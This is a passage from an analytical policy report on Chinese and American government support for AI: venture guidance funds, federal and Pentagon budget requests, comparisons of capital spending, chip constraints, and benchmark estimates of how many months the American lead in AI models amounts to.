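Official reports differ even on the size of the three regional funds that make up the fund's middle layer. Ouyang (2025), in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors*, writes that they should exceed 50 billion yuan "in total". China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) gives 50 billion "each". Wang gives registered sizes of 30 to 47 billion each. A total of 50 billion would be hard to reconcile with the 100 billion of central money passing through the three funds, so "each" is more likely to be right.

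On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a 2 trillion yuan plan for data centres. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, pointed out that officials had given that number in January 2025 as the total investment they expected over five years. This averages 400 billion yuan a year from all investors. Bank of America had forecast the same amount for 2025 from the government alone. Adding the two figures would probably count many of the same buildings twice.

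### From the ministry to the company

Money from the national venture fund passes through several hands before a company can spend it.

1. The central government puts its 100 billion yuan into a national fund company.
2. This company invests in the three regional funds, and local governments, state firms, banks and private investors add their own money.
3. The regional funds buy shares in sub-funds, which private venture capitalists typically run. Officials want more than 600 of these. A regional fund may not be the largest investor in any of them, and their average size may not exceed 1 billion yuan.
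4. The sub-funds buy shares in companies and must put at least 70 percent of their capital into young ones.

Officials expect 100 billion to become a trillion because each layer of funds adds money from other investors. If other investors raise the regional funds to 150 billion, for instance, and the regional funds supply a fifth of each sub-fund, the sub-funds will hold 750 billion. The government also relies on private managers to judge companies that its officials don't understand.

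However, each layer has its own interests, and Wang, who interviewed investors and start-up employees in China, argues that these make patient money impatient. Local officials change posts every three to five years, so they favour projects that show results before their next review. Many funds also require the companies they invest in to bring business back to the local economy. A city might insist on a new office or factory when the company would rather spend the money on years of research.

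Private managers add a buyback clause, which requires a company to buy back the investor's shares with interest if it fails to list on a stock exchange by a set date or misses a target for revenue or value. This makes the equity stake close to a loan. Wang found such clauses in more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private equity deals, and in about two thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Investors have begun to pursue founders' assets, and founders who cannot pay end up on a national blacklist of debtors. Under guidance from the Supreme People's Court, investors must use the buyback right within six months, which gives them another reason to act quickly. Wang concludes that a 20-year investment horizon at the top can shrink to three to five years by the time the money reaches a company.

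Beijing knows about these problems. A January 2025 policy from the General Office of the State Council told governments not to set up funds to lure companies from elsewhere, run duplicate funds in the same field, or leave money idle. It also encouraged them to cut or abolish local investment ratios and said managers' fees should generally be based on capital paid in or invested. Xinhua reported that an NDRC official promised the new national fund would not require local reinvestment, so Wang's point about reinvestment applies to guidance funds in general but may not apply to the national one. However, these rules don't remove the officials' incentives, and the buyback clauses come from private investors.

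Some of the state's money also replaces private and foreign investment that the two governments helped to reduce. Deals with a foreign investor accounted for 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 but only about 20 percent in 2023. President Biden's 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum technology sped up the decline. Chinese regulators restricted the wealth products through which savers had financed private funds, and from 2021 they cracked down on Alibaba and other internet companies. Total state investment therefore overstates the advantage to Chinese start-ups, which might have raised some of the money from private or foreign investors under different policies.

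### Waste, and what it may have bought

When Beijing names a priority, local governments, private investors and founders all pursue it at once. By mid-2023, Wang reports, China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total, and many of them were nearly identical. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called this a significant waste of resources, especially computing power. The industry ministry then published guidelines for humanoid robots in November 2023, and more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years.

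Data centres are the most expensive case. The government planned to move heavy computing to western provinces, where power is cheap, but many of the more than 500 projects that developers proposed in 2023 and 2024 were elsewhere. Many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. Because China is short of advanced chips, spare capacity in these data centres doesn't necessarily help anyone train a frontier model. Legislators therefore need to know how heavily China's data centres are used and which chips they contain, as well as how many it is building.

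The number of Chinese AI companies that have closed may be weak evidence of a bubble. Wang reports that about 80,000 closed or deregistered in two years, which Chinese commentators take as a sign of one, but 1.4 million companies met the broad definition that Beraja and colleagues used. If the 80,000 come from a similarly broad count, fewer than 6 percent closed or deregistered, which would be unremarkable for young companies.

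Wang accepts that the system wastes capital but thinks it also builds industries, and electric cars are her main example. About 500 Chinese electric-car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 with the help of subsidies, tax breaks and easy licences. About 400 of them closed after the state began to withdraw subsidies in 2020, and their investors lost money. The survivors had learned to build cars very cheaply, and China gained an export industry. In 2025 BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars, 38 percent more than Tesla.

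She sees the same pattern beginning in AI. Competition among the many models cut the price of using one by more than 90 percent. In the first half of 2025, models on China's public clouds processed nearly five times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as in all of 2024. In February 2026, Chinese models overtook American ones for the first time on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. A month later, Chinese models accounted for about 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models that anyone can run.

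It is hard to tell how much of this the state's money achieved. Several of the developers Wang names, including Alibaba and Tencent, were already internet giants, and foreign venture capital had paid for their early growth. Better engineering also makes models cheaper, with or without subsidies. The usage figures have limits too, since free downloads earn developers nothing and OpenRouter's figures exclude the many customers who buy directly from developers.

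Electric cars are also a precedent picked from the successes, and state support has achieved less in chips. The Big Fund's phases add up to 687 billion yuan since 2014, more than eleven times the size of the AI fund, and they helped to build companies such as the chipmaker SMIC. Yet the five-year plan of March 2026 still promised "unconventional measures" for integrated circuits because China remains behind. Subsidised competition seems to work best where many firms can enter and learn by producing in volume. It has worked less well where progress depends on machines that foreign suppliers won't sell. AI needs both cheap production and advanced chips, so neither precedent shows how well state support for AI will work.

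The kind of success matters for the competition argument, because the evidence is mostly about cheap models and wide use, with little about who builds the most capable system first. A cheap Chinese model can take customers from an American company whether or not Congress delays the next frontier model by a month. Wang argues that funding is not what holds Chinese AI companies back, and she recommends a trade response, in which governments worried about these companies limit access to their own markets.

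### Whether state investors choose good companies

The size of the government funds would hardly matter outside China if officials mostly backed hopeless companies. Beraja and colleagues tested whether they did, using the same data that produced the $184 billion estimate. Only 27 percent of the funds' money went straight to companies, so the researchers traced the rest through up to four layers of other funds, until they could link more than 90 percent of it to firms that make or sell something. They compared these investments with about 331,000 investments by private funds, and measured each firm's performance by the number of AI software products it had produced before and after it received money.

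State funds invested in weaker companies. At the time of investment, a typical privately backed firm had produced three times as much software as a typical state-backed firm. But the state-backed firms then grew faster than the privately backed ones, increasing their output by around 500 percent by the end of 2023. They also did much better than firms with no venture money. Beraja and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with the view that the funds merely waste money or reward cronies.

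Percentage growth makes gains look larger for firms that start low. Suppose a state-backed firm goes from 2 products to 12, a rise of 500 percent, while a privately backed firm goes from 6 to 30, a rise of 400 percent. The privately backed firm has a lower growth rate but has added 24 products, compared with 10 for the state-backed firm. In the actual data, the privately backed firms also still had the larger total output.

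The study also found that private investors tend to follow the state. In the sample, 4,115 AI firms had both state and private backing, and the state invested first in about 71 percent of them. Private investment was much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when the government money had come through another fund. The researchers infer that private investors treat the government's choice as a signal, especially for firms with little software to show. The state may also come first partly because its funds look for younger companies. If the signal matters, the national venture fund may send a weak one, because it invests mainly through private sub-funds.

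State funds were also spread more evenly across the country than private ones, and relative to the number of AI firms, they were most over-represented in poorer provinces. Funds from a company's home region did better than outside funds, although the companies they chose had looked no more promising beforehand. Local knowledge may explain their better results. This distribution suggests that much of the money serves regional development, a reasonable aim for a government but a different one from reaching the frontier first.

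None of this proves that state money caused the growth. Officials may have picked firms that were about to grow anyway, or state backing may have helped firms win government customers. A count of software products also gives a leading language model the same weight as a minor program. Beraja and colleagues write that more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justifies the investment, and whether other policies would have achieved more with the same money. Their data end in 2023, before the state set up the AI fund and the national venture fund.

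## Counting US government support

Federal spending on AI is easier to trace than China's because Congress has to approve it in public. The totals are still misleading because news reports tend not to distinguish between the amounts a president requests, Congress approves and agencies promise. The largest sums in 2026 were all presidential requests.

### Requested, enacted, pledged

The president requests a sum for the coming fiscal year, which starts on 1 October (fiscal 2027 began in October 2026). Congress then enacts that sum, a different one, or nothing. Once a law provides the money, an agency obligates it by signing contracts, and the Treasury pays as the work proceeds. According to The Vanguard's *Pentagon obligated $148.5B of $152.4B in OBBBA funding* (2026), the Pentagon had obligated nearly all the money it got from a 2025 law by the end of fiscal 2026. Contractors may not have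 received all of it yet.

A pledge is an announcement by an agency or a company of what it will contribute to a programme. It has no fixed place in this sequence, and it may include money or equipment that the agency or company already had.

### Civilian research and the Genesis Mission

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists a request of $2.8 billion for AI research in fiscal 2026, out of $7.8 billion for all computing and networking research. The 2026 figure is still the request, even though the council published it in May 2026, a year after the president sent his budget to Congress. It includes research by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. But it follows the federal budget's narrow definition of AI, which Colvin and colleagues also used for China,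 and powerful computers are in a separate category.

Washington adopted the National Security Commission on AI's language about competition with China but not its proposed research budget. The commission wanted funding to double each year to $32 billion in 2026, which implies $4 billion for 2023. The 2026 request was below that 2023 figure and less than a tenth of the 2026 target. Even if all of the $7.8 billion counted as AI, it would be under a quarter of the target.

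The government's main new civilian effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. It uses the supercomputers and data of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories to apply AI to scientific problems. Its goal is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. In March 2026 the department offered $293 million to teams from laboratories, universities and companies, as Liu (2026) reports in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. First-phase awards are worth $500,000 to $750,000, and second-phase awards are worth $6 million to $15 million over three years.

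In July, the White House announced a much larger sum in *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). More than 15 agencies promised research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and the use of facilities. The White House didn't separate new money from old, and it described much of the data and computing power as resources the laboratories and other agencies already have. Congress had not yet passed any spending bill for fiscal 2027, so agencies could promise only what they already had or hoped to get. The $5 billion may also include the $293 million. Adding the pledge to the agencies' ordinary budgets could therefore count the same money twice.

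Companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. This is help from industry to the government, so it doesn't belong in a count of state support.

The Department of Energy requested $1.2 billion in fiscal 2027 for a new office that would run the Genesis Mission and support AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories, according to its budget justification, *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum*. Congress gave the office nothing in 2025 or 2026. Both chambers rejected the new request, FedScoop reports, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing offices. The House bill supports the mission from within the $8.5 billion it gives the department's Office of Science,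 according to *Fleischmann Remarks at Rules Committee on H.R. 9022*. Darío Gil, who leads the mission, told FedScoop that funding limits what it can achieve.

Meanwhile, the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for basic research in most sciences, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. The $4.8 billion cut is four times the budget of the proposed AI and quantum office. Only part of it would fall on AI, and Congress may refuse it. But Asad Ramzanali, a science official under President Biden, pointed out to Liu that the NSF had funded research behind today's AI for decades, and that later advances may come from biologists or mathematicians. If both requests became law, the government would expand its AI programme while probably weakening the scientific research that supports it.

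### Two totals for military computing

The military requests are far larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) asks for $350 billion outside the annual spending bills, in addition to $1.1 trillion within them. Section 7, on new technology and autonomy, comes to $102.5 billion:

- $53.6 billion for "Drone Dominance"
- $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure"
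- $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", most of whose details are classified
- $0.5 billion for projects that use AI in such work as intelligence reports, manufacturing and maintenance

Press reports give two figures for the cost of the computing. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned data centres secure enough for secret work, along with the chips and supercomputers to fill them.

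The $29.5 billion is probably part of the $46 billion. Both programmes are meant to replace scattered clusters of chips with a planned system that the government owns. The $46 billion also covers some computing that contractors own and operate, regional centres in the United States and abroad, and portable units for use in the field, which could account for the other $16.5 billion. This is an inference, because Section 7 doesn't use the name "AI Arsenal", but adding the two figures to get $75.5 billion would almost certainly count the same data centres twice.

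It is also unclear how many years the sums cover. In section 7, the Pentagon calls the drone programme a "multi-year investment" and gives no period for the computing funds, so neither sum can be treated as one year's spending.

The drone money is also mostly not for AI:

| Part of the drone request | Billions | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and signals of future demand | $16.9 | Unmanned aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles |
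| Counter-drone defence | $14.4 | Protection for more than 250 sites, including interceptors |
| Logistics | $13.5 | Leased sites and thousands of modular containers |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 | Software and controls that let machines work together |
| Force generation | $4.3 | Personnel, exercises and upkeep |

Only the $4.5 billion for collaborative autonomy, about 8 percent of the total, is mainly for software that most people would call AI. Some of the drones will also carry AI, but containers and interceptors don't help anyone train a better model. Adding the $4.5 billion to the three AI lines above gives about $53 billion for AI, out of the section's $102.5 billion.

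### What Congress had done by December 2026

The Pentagon asked for all of this money through reconciliation. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. It may deal only with spending, revenue and the debt limit. Republicans had used the procedure twice since 2025, for Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill" in July of that year and for nearly $70 billion of immigration enforcement a year later (Santaliz, 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*).

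The third attempt stalled. House Republicans proposed a framework in July 2026 with $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted it by two votes (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The Senate held no vote before the midterm elections in November, which the Republicans lost. On 12 November Trump told Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion "immediately", before Democrats took over Congress in January.

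Members of his own party were doubtful. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said that a $350 billion bill "is not going to happen" and suggested about $100 billion, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. House Republicans told Santaliz that the bill had no chance of passing without spending cuts to offset it. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said it was an open question whether the bill would pass, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*.

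Rogers's smaller bill would not cover even section 7, let alone the other seven sections of the request. Military computing would have to compete for funding with missiles, which the armed forces had used up in large numbers in the war with Iran.

The annual spending bills are another route, which House appropriators preferred for recurring purchases. MeriTalk notes that they called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated" in their report. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft bill, summarised in *Defense, 2027*, would move nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into regular spending. MeriTalk lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions among the priorities the Senate would fund this way. The draft provides $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, including $3 billion for a Pentagon group that works on autonomous systems. This money would not cover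 the data centres unless the bill also named them.

None of the twelve spending bills for fiscal 2027 had become law by 30 November. IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported that the House had passed three and the Senate none. The government was running on a temporary law due to expire on 11 December, and another appeared inevitable, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. The White House was preparing for an extension to 31 March 2027, according to the law firm Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). Democratic majorities would by then be in place to write the final bills.

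Such an extension matters more to AI than to older programmes because it leaves out anything new by default. It keeps most other funding at last year's level, as Rosenberg (2026) explains in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*. The White House asked for exceptions for 22 Pentagon programmes and promised a further list. Those that Rosenberg and Akin single out include missile defence, submarines and a new battleship. The AI Arsenal is a new programme, so it gets no funding without an exception or a separate law. At the beginning of December 2026, Congress had enacted none of the $46 billion.

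### Help outside the AI budget

Some of the most valuable support isn't labelled as AI spending in the budget. Loans are the largest item by face value. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital the authority to lend up to $200 billion to companies and projects important to defence. The government has to set aside only a "credit subsidy", which is its estimate of what the loans will cost after repayments. The Pentagon requested another $20 billion for this in fiscal 2027. If that sum supported the full $200 billion, the expected cost would be ten cents for each dollar lent. The office lends for supply chains and critical technologies in general, so mines may qualify as well as AI companies. The office also held back part of its existing money for 2027, The Vanguard reports.

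The Pentagon has also requested $1 billion to start a National Security Investment Fund, which would buy shares in companies in industries with long development times, including AI hardware, energy and minerals. After that, the fund would be financed by its returns and asset sales. It resembles a Chinese guidance fund in purpose, though not in size, and Congress hasn't yet provided the money.

The US government has already taken a large stake in one chipmaker, Intel. In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would pay $8.9 billion for about a tenth of the company. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants that Intel had won under the CHIPS and Science Act but not yet received, and the rest came from a programme to make secure chips for the government. An analyst who counts both the grants and the shares therefore counts the same money twice. The deal also gave the government a financial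 interest in a company that its chip policy affects.

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for companies to build chip factories in the United States and created a tax credit for part of the cost. Congress raised that credit from 25 to 35 percent in 2025. The subsidies cover chips for cars and weapons as well as AI, and a new factory takes years to build. But frontier AI developers depend on a few chipmakers, so they benefit if some of the supply moves away from Taiwan.

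Tax relief reaches AI more quickly. The 2025 law lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment, including servers, in the year they start using it. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a profitable company that buys $1 billion of servers can take $210 million off its tax bill at once instead of over several years. Its later deductions will be smaller, so the benefit comes from paying tax later, like an interest-free loan from the Treasury. Every industry gets this relief, but it is worth most to companies that buy a lot of equipment and have profits to tax, which favours the large cloud companies over start-ups that still lose money.

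Land and permits cost the Treasury even less. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and to make federal sites available for them. The Energy Department then chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge, where private companies would build data centres and power plants. The value to a developer of opening a data centre a year sooner does not appear in any budget.

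### Who receives the money

The main sums stood as follows at the beginning of December 2026. They overlap and cover different periods, so they shouldn't be added up.

| Item | Amount | Status | Main recipients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research, fiscal 2026 | $2.8 billion | Requested | Universities, laboratories and military researchers | National Science and Technology Council |
| Genesis Mission awards | $293 million | Offered in March 2026 | Research teams | Liu |
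| Genesis Mission, federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Pledged, share of new money unknown | Research teams and government facilities | White House |
| AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Requested; both chambers rejected it | National laboratories and supercomputer suppliers | Department of Energy, FedScoop |
| Military AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion, probably including the $29.5 billion AI Arsenal | Requested through reconciliation | Chipmakers, builders and computing contractors | Department of War, DefenseScoop |
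| Drone programme | $53.6 billion over several years | Requested through reconciliation; Senate draft has $6.2 billion for drones and defences | Drone makers and other defence contractors | Department of War, Senate Appropriations Committee |
| Pentagon loans | Up to $200 billion | Lending authority enacted in 2025 | Defence suppliers in many industries | Department of War |
| Pentagon investment fund | $1 billion | Requested | Companies in many strategic industries | Department of War |

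Very little of this goes to the companies that build frontier models. Their most direct federal income comes from selling to the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The combined maximum is $800 million, but the companies may receive less, and the money pays for work rather than for training the next model. Part of the support in the Genesis Mission goes from industry to the government, in the form of computing and models.

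The $46 billion would increase government support considerably, but mostly for firms other than frontier developers. Nvidia and its competitors would sell the chips, and construction companies would build the data centres. Frontier developers might gain a larger military customer, because the Pentagon wants to run commercial models on its new machines. But they would also have to compete with another rich buyer for scarce chips.

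The US government pays for research, lends to suppliers, owns part of Intel, subsidises chip factories and has asked for military computing on a far larger scale than any civilian programme. The claim that America relies on private money alone while China relies on the state is therefore false for the country as a whole, but it is close to true for the training of American frontier models. Private capital spending is far larger than federal support, and most federal help comes as tax relief, land, permits and orders instead of grants.

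The Pentagon's $102.5 billion doesn't prove that American developers already get as much help as Chinese ones, because most of the money would buy other things and Congress hasn't granted it. But people who want lighter safety rules to compensate for Chinese subsidies can't claim that American developers get no support. A company that deducts the full cost of its servers immediately, builds on federal land and sells to the armed forces receives state support, even if its accounts show no subsidy.

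## Comparing the two countries' resources and the size of the lead

Even with the highest estimate of state support included, China's total investment is far below that of American technology companies. The investment firm Capital Group puts the capital expenditure (capex, meaning spending on long-lived equipment, here mostly data centres and chips) of major American technology companies at $425 billion in 2025 and $791 billion in 2026. Its figures for their Chinese counterparts are $57 billion and $118 billion. Lee (2026) points out in *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* that the ratio of American to Chinese spending falls only slightly, from about 7.5 to 6.7. The gap in dollars grows from $368 billion to $673 billion.

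### Adding public money to private money

Capital Group counts companies, so its figures miss what the Chinese state pays for directly. The broadest estimate for 2025 is Bank of America's forecast for China, which comes to $84–98 billion, including up to $56 billion of government money. Compared with the large American companies alone:

$425 billion ÷ $98 billion ≈ 4.3

$425 billion ÷ $84 billion ≈ 5.1

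Even at the top of the bank's range, Beijing would have to spend another $327 billion a year to close the gap with public money. That would raise its spending nearly sevenfold, from $56 billion to $383 billion. American public money hardly affects the comparison. The federal request for AI research was less than 1 percent of $425 billion, and Congress had not enacted the much larger sum for military computing.

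Adding Capital Group's $57 billion figure to the bank's $84–98 billion would count company spending twice, because the bank's total already includes private companies. The $57 billion of company capex and $56 billion of government money add up to $113 billion, which is above the top of the bank's range. Either the government spent less than its maximum, some of the companies' capex wasn't for AI, or Capital Group and the bank count spending differently.

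Figures for investment in AI companies need the same care. Stanford University's AI Index, which Lee cites, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But if investors put a dollar into OpenAI, and OpenAI pays it to a cloud company that buys servers, the dollar counts as both investment and capex. The Chinese figure may also be out of date or too narrow, since Lee reports that Chinese AI start-ups raised more than $16.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI raised about $172 billion in the same three months.

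| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex of large technology companies, 2025 | $425 billion | $57 billion | 7.5 |
| Capex of large technology companies, 2026 | $791 billion | $118 billion | 6.7 |
| American companies' capex against all Chinese AI spending, 2025 | $425 billion | $84–98 billion | 4.3–5.1 |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 |

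The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies did in 2025, according to BOFIT. I would use the third row for the claim that Chinese state support has put America at a disadvantage, because only that row includes state money.

That row is still a rough comparison, and it probably overstates the American lead. Capital Group's figure covers everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses, while Bank of America's covers only AI. A dollar may also buy more in China, where builders and engineers earn less. If a quarter of the American capex had nothing to do with AI, and a dollar bought 50% more in China, the American companies' spending would have been worth about 2.2 to 2.5 times China's. The second assumption is generous to China, because lower wages don't make Nvidia chips cheaper.

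The table understates the computing power Chinese companies can use, because they also rent some abroad. Rent is a running cost, and the capital spending belongs to the data centre's owner. Neither country's figure properly covers military computing, and nobody outside the Chinese armed forces knows what they spend on it.

The American companies can keep spending partly because they sell computing power to customers worldwide. Lee cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that China's big cloud companies earn 90 to 95 percent of their revenue at home, where a price war has cut what they can charge. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to 67.68 billion yuan, while its net profit fell 75 percent. State investors can't supply the customers, although they can pay for a data centre that a company can't afford.

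### Chips, electricity and engineers

Even with the missing $327 billion, China could not have bought the same computing power, because export controls stop it from buying the best chips and its own factories can't yet make equivalents. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China's main near-term bottleneck is its capacity to make advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so they use an older type and print the finest patterns in several passes. This produces more faulty chips and raises the cost of each good one. Chan cites a report that Chinese chipmakers aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years.

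Memory is another obstacle for China, because an AI processor sits idle unless very fast memory keeps it supplied with data. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* (December 2026), the Chinese company CXMT now makes a type of this memory that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable.

The chips China does produce are much weaker than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* puts Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running a finished model, so on paper it would take 25 Huawei chips to match one Rubin. Huawei connects hundreds of chips into one large system, which Chan says performs well but uses more power than comparable American systems. Epoch AI's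 *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the chips' software as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

China's electricity supply helps here because a country with plenty of power can run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for a lack of chips. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, a December 2026 essay on how Americans perceive China's progress, accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States and notes that industry uses almost two thirds of it. The power gap that OpenAI complained of is a real problem but a different one from China's, because it limits how fast American companies can plug in their chips.

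China has many good engineers, and Chan notes that Chinese researchers make up a large share of those at the leading AI conferences. But many of these researchers work in America. Qian cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at one in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of chips also makes recruiting harder, because less computing power means fewer chances to try out ideas.

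Much of China's computing power comes from American chips that it rents abroad or smuggles in. Mint cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign computing makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) cites a higher estimate of the smuggled share from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch estimates that the chips smuggled through 2025 were equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s, or roughly a third of China's total. The two estimates may cover different dates or define the total differently. Either way, better enforcement could take away more computing power than China's chipmakers can quickly replace.

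### How analysts measure the lead

Analysts usually measure the American lead by taking a Chinese model's score on a set of tests, finding the first American model to reach that score, and counting the months between the two releases. The result depends on which tests and models they choose.

Epoch AI, which combines the results of many tests into one index, finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The scores are uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3 model of July 2025 scored 145.3, with a margin of error from 141.9 to 148.4. American models had passed the lower figure months before, but none in Epoch's data had reached the upper one by then. The average gap across many models is therefore more reliable than the gap for any single model.

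The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models carry out cyberattacks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and set them longer exercises in simulated networks. One of these exercises has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as American models from February, and about as well on the 32-step exercise as an American model from November 2025. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It considers the evidence from the long exercises weaker because it has fewer of them. AISI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The two open models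 were Chinese, so this is close to comparing China with America, but it leaves out any Chinese model that its developer keeps closed.

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails American models vary with the method used. DeepSeek presented it as roughly level with the American models of the time. AISI found it five months behind on the short cyber tasks, and on the 32-step exercise it did worse than an American model released seven months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in five fields and put it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* (May 2026). It nearly matched the best American models in mathematics but was much weaker in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and programming. The Decoder adds that CAISI probably has its own political agenda, and that an independent index showed a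 steady gap, while CAISI found a widening one.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models from 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 |
| Sacks, June 2026 | His own assessment | 6–9 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyberattacks | 4–7 |

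*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, put the lead at three to six months in May 2025, based on expert opinion and ratings from users who compared models' answers. By May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Sacks's figure falls within the range of these test results, though it isn't a test result itself.

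Converting a percentage gap in test scores into a lead in months requires knowing how fast scores on that test were rising. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October 2026 analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, which used a test where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. In November, Tom's Hardware reported scores from a different index, where the best Chinese model had 47 points and the best American one had 65, a gap of 28 percent. The two comparisons used different models and different tests, and on an easy test even a much weaker model scores close to the best.

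### Estimates from the end of 2026

The newest measurement also concerns cyberattacks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Barry finds that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware calls this a gap "in intelligence", which overstates it, because the index covers only cyber skills. The same article projects that the overall gap could grow to nine months. Mint put the lead so far at around six months and also expected it to widen.

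Their reason is the crackdown on Chinese access to American technology that autumn, which included a rule on overseas data centres that took effect on 19 November. According to people familiar with the companies, quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all its foreign computing power. Tencent's president said publicly that its model training would slow.

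A longer interval between releases increases the average gap even if each new model is as close to the frontier at launch as before. Suppose every new Chinese model matches the American frontier of six months earlier. With a release every six months, the newest Chinese model is six months behind on its first day and 12 months behind just before its successor appears, or nine on average. With a release every 12 months, the gap grows to 18 months before the next release and averages 12. Measuring on launch day would give six months in both cases. Several Chinese companies release models at different times, which makes the gap vary less, but the rule affects many of them at once.

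A longer lead should weaken the case against regulation, since America would have more time to spare. In a passage that Qian quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". By this reasoning, the country can slow down for safety by up to the length of its lead. But when Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. In July 2026 Sacks cited the success of Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a reason not to slow American developers with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Anyone who opposes rules when the lead shrinks should be willing to say how large a lead would make them acceptable.

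### Leads in adoption, robotics and military use

The lead in months refers only to the two countries' best models. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not mainly trying to build AGI, and that China is also competing on cheap models, wide use of AI, and machines that act in the physical world.

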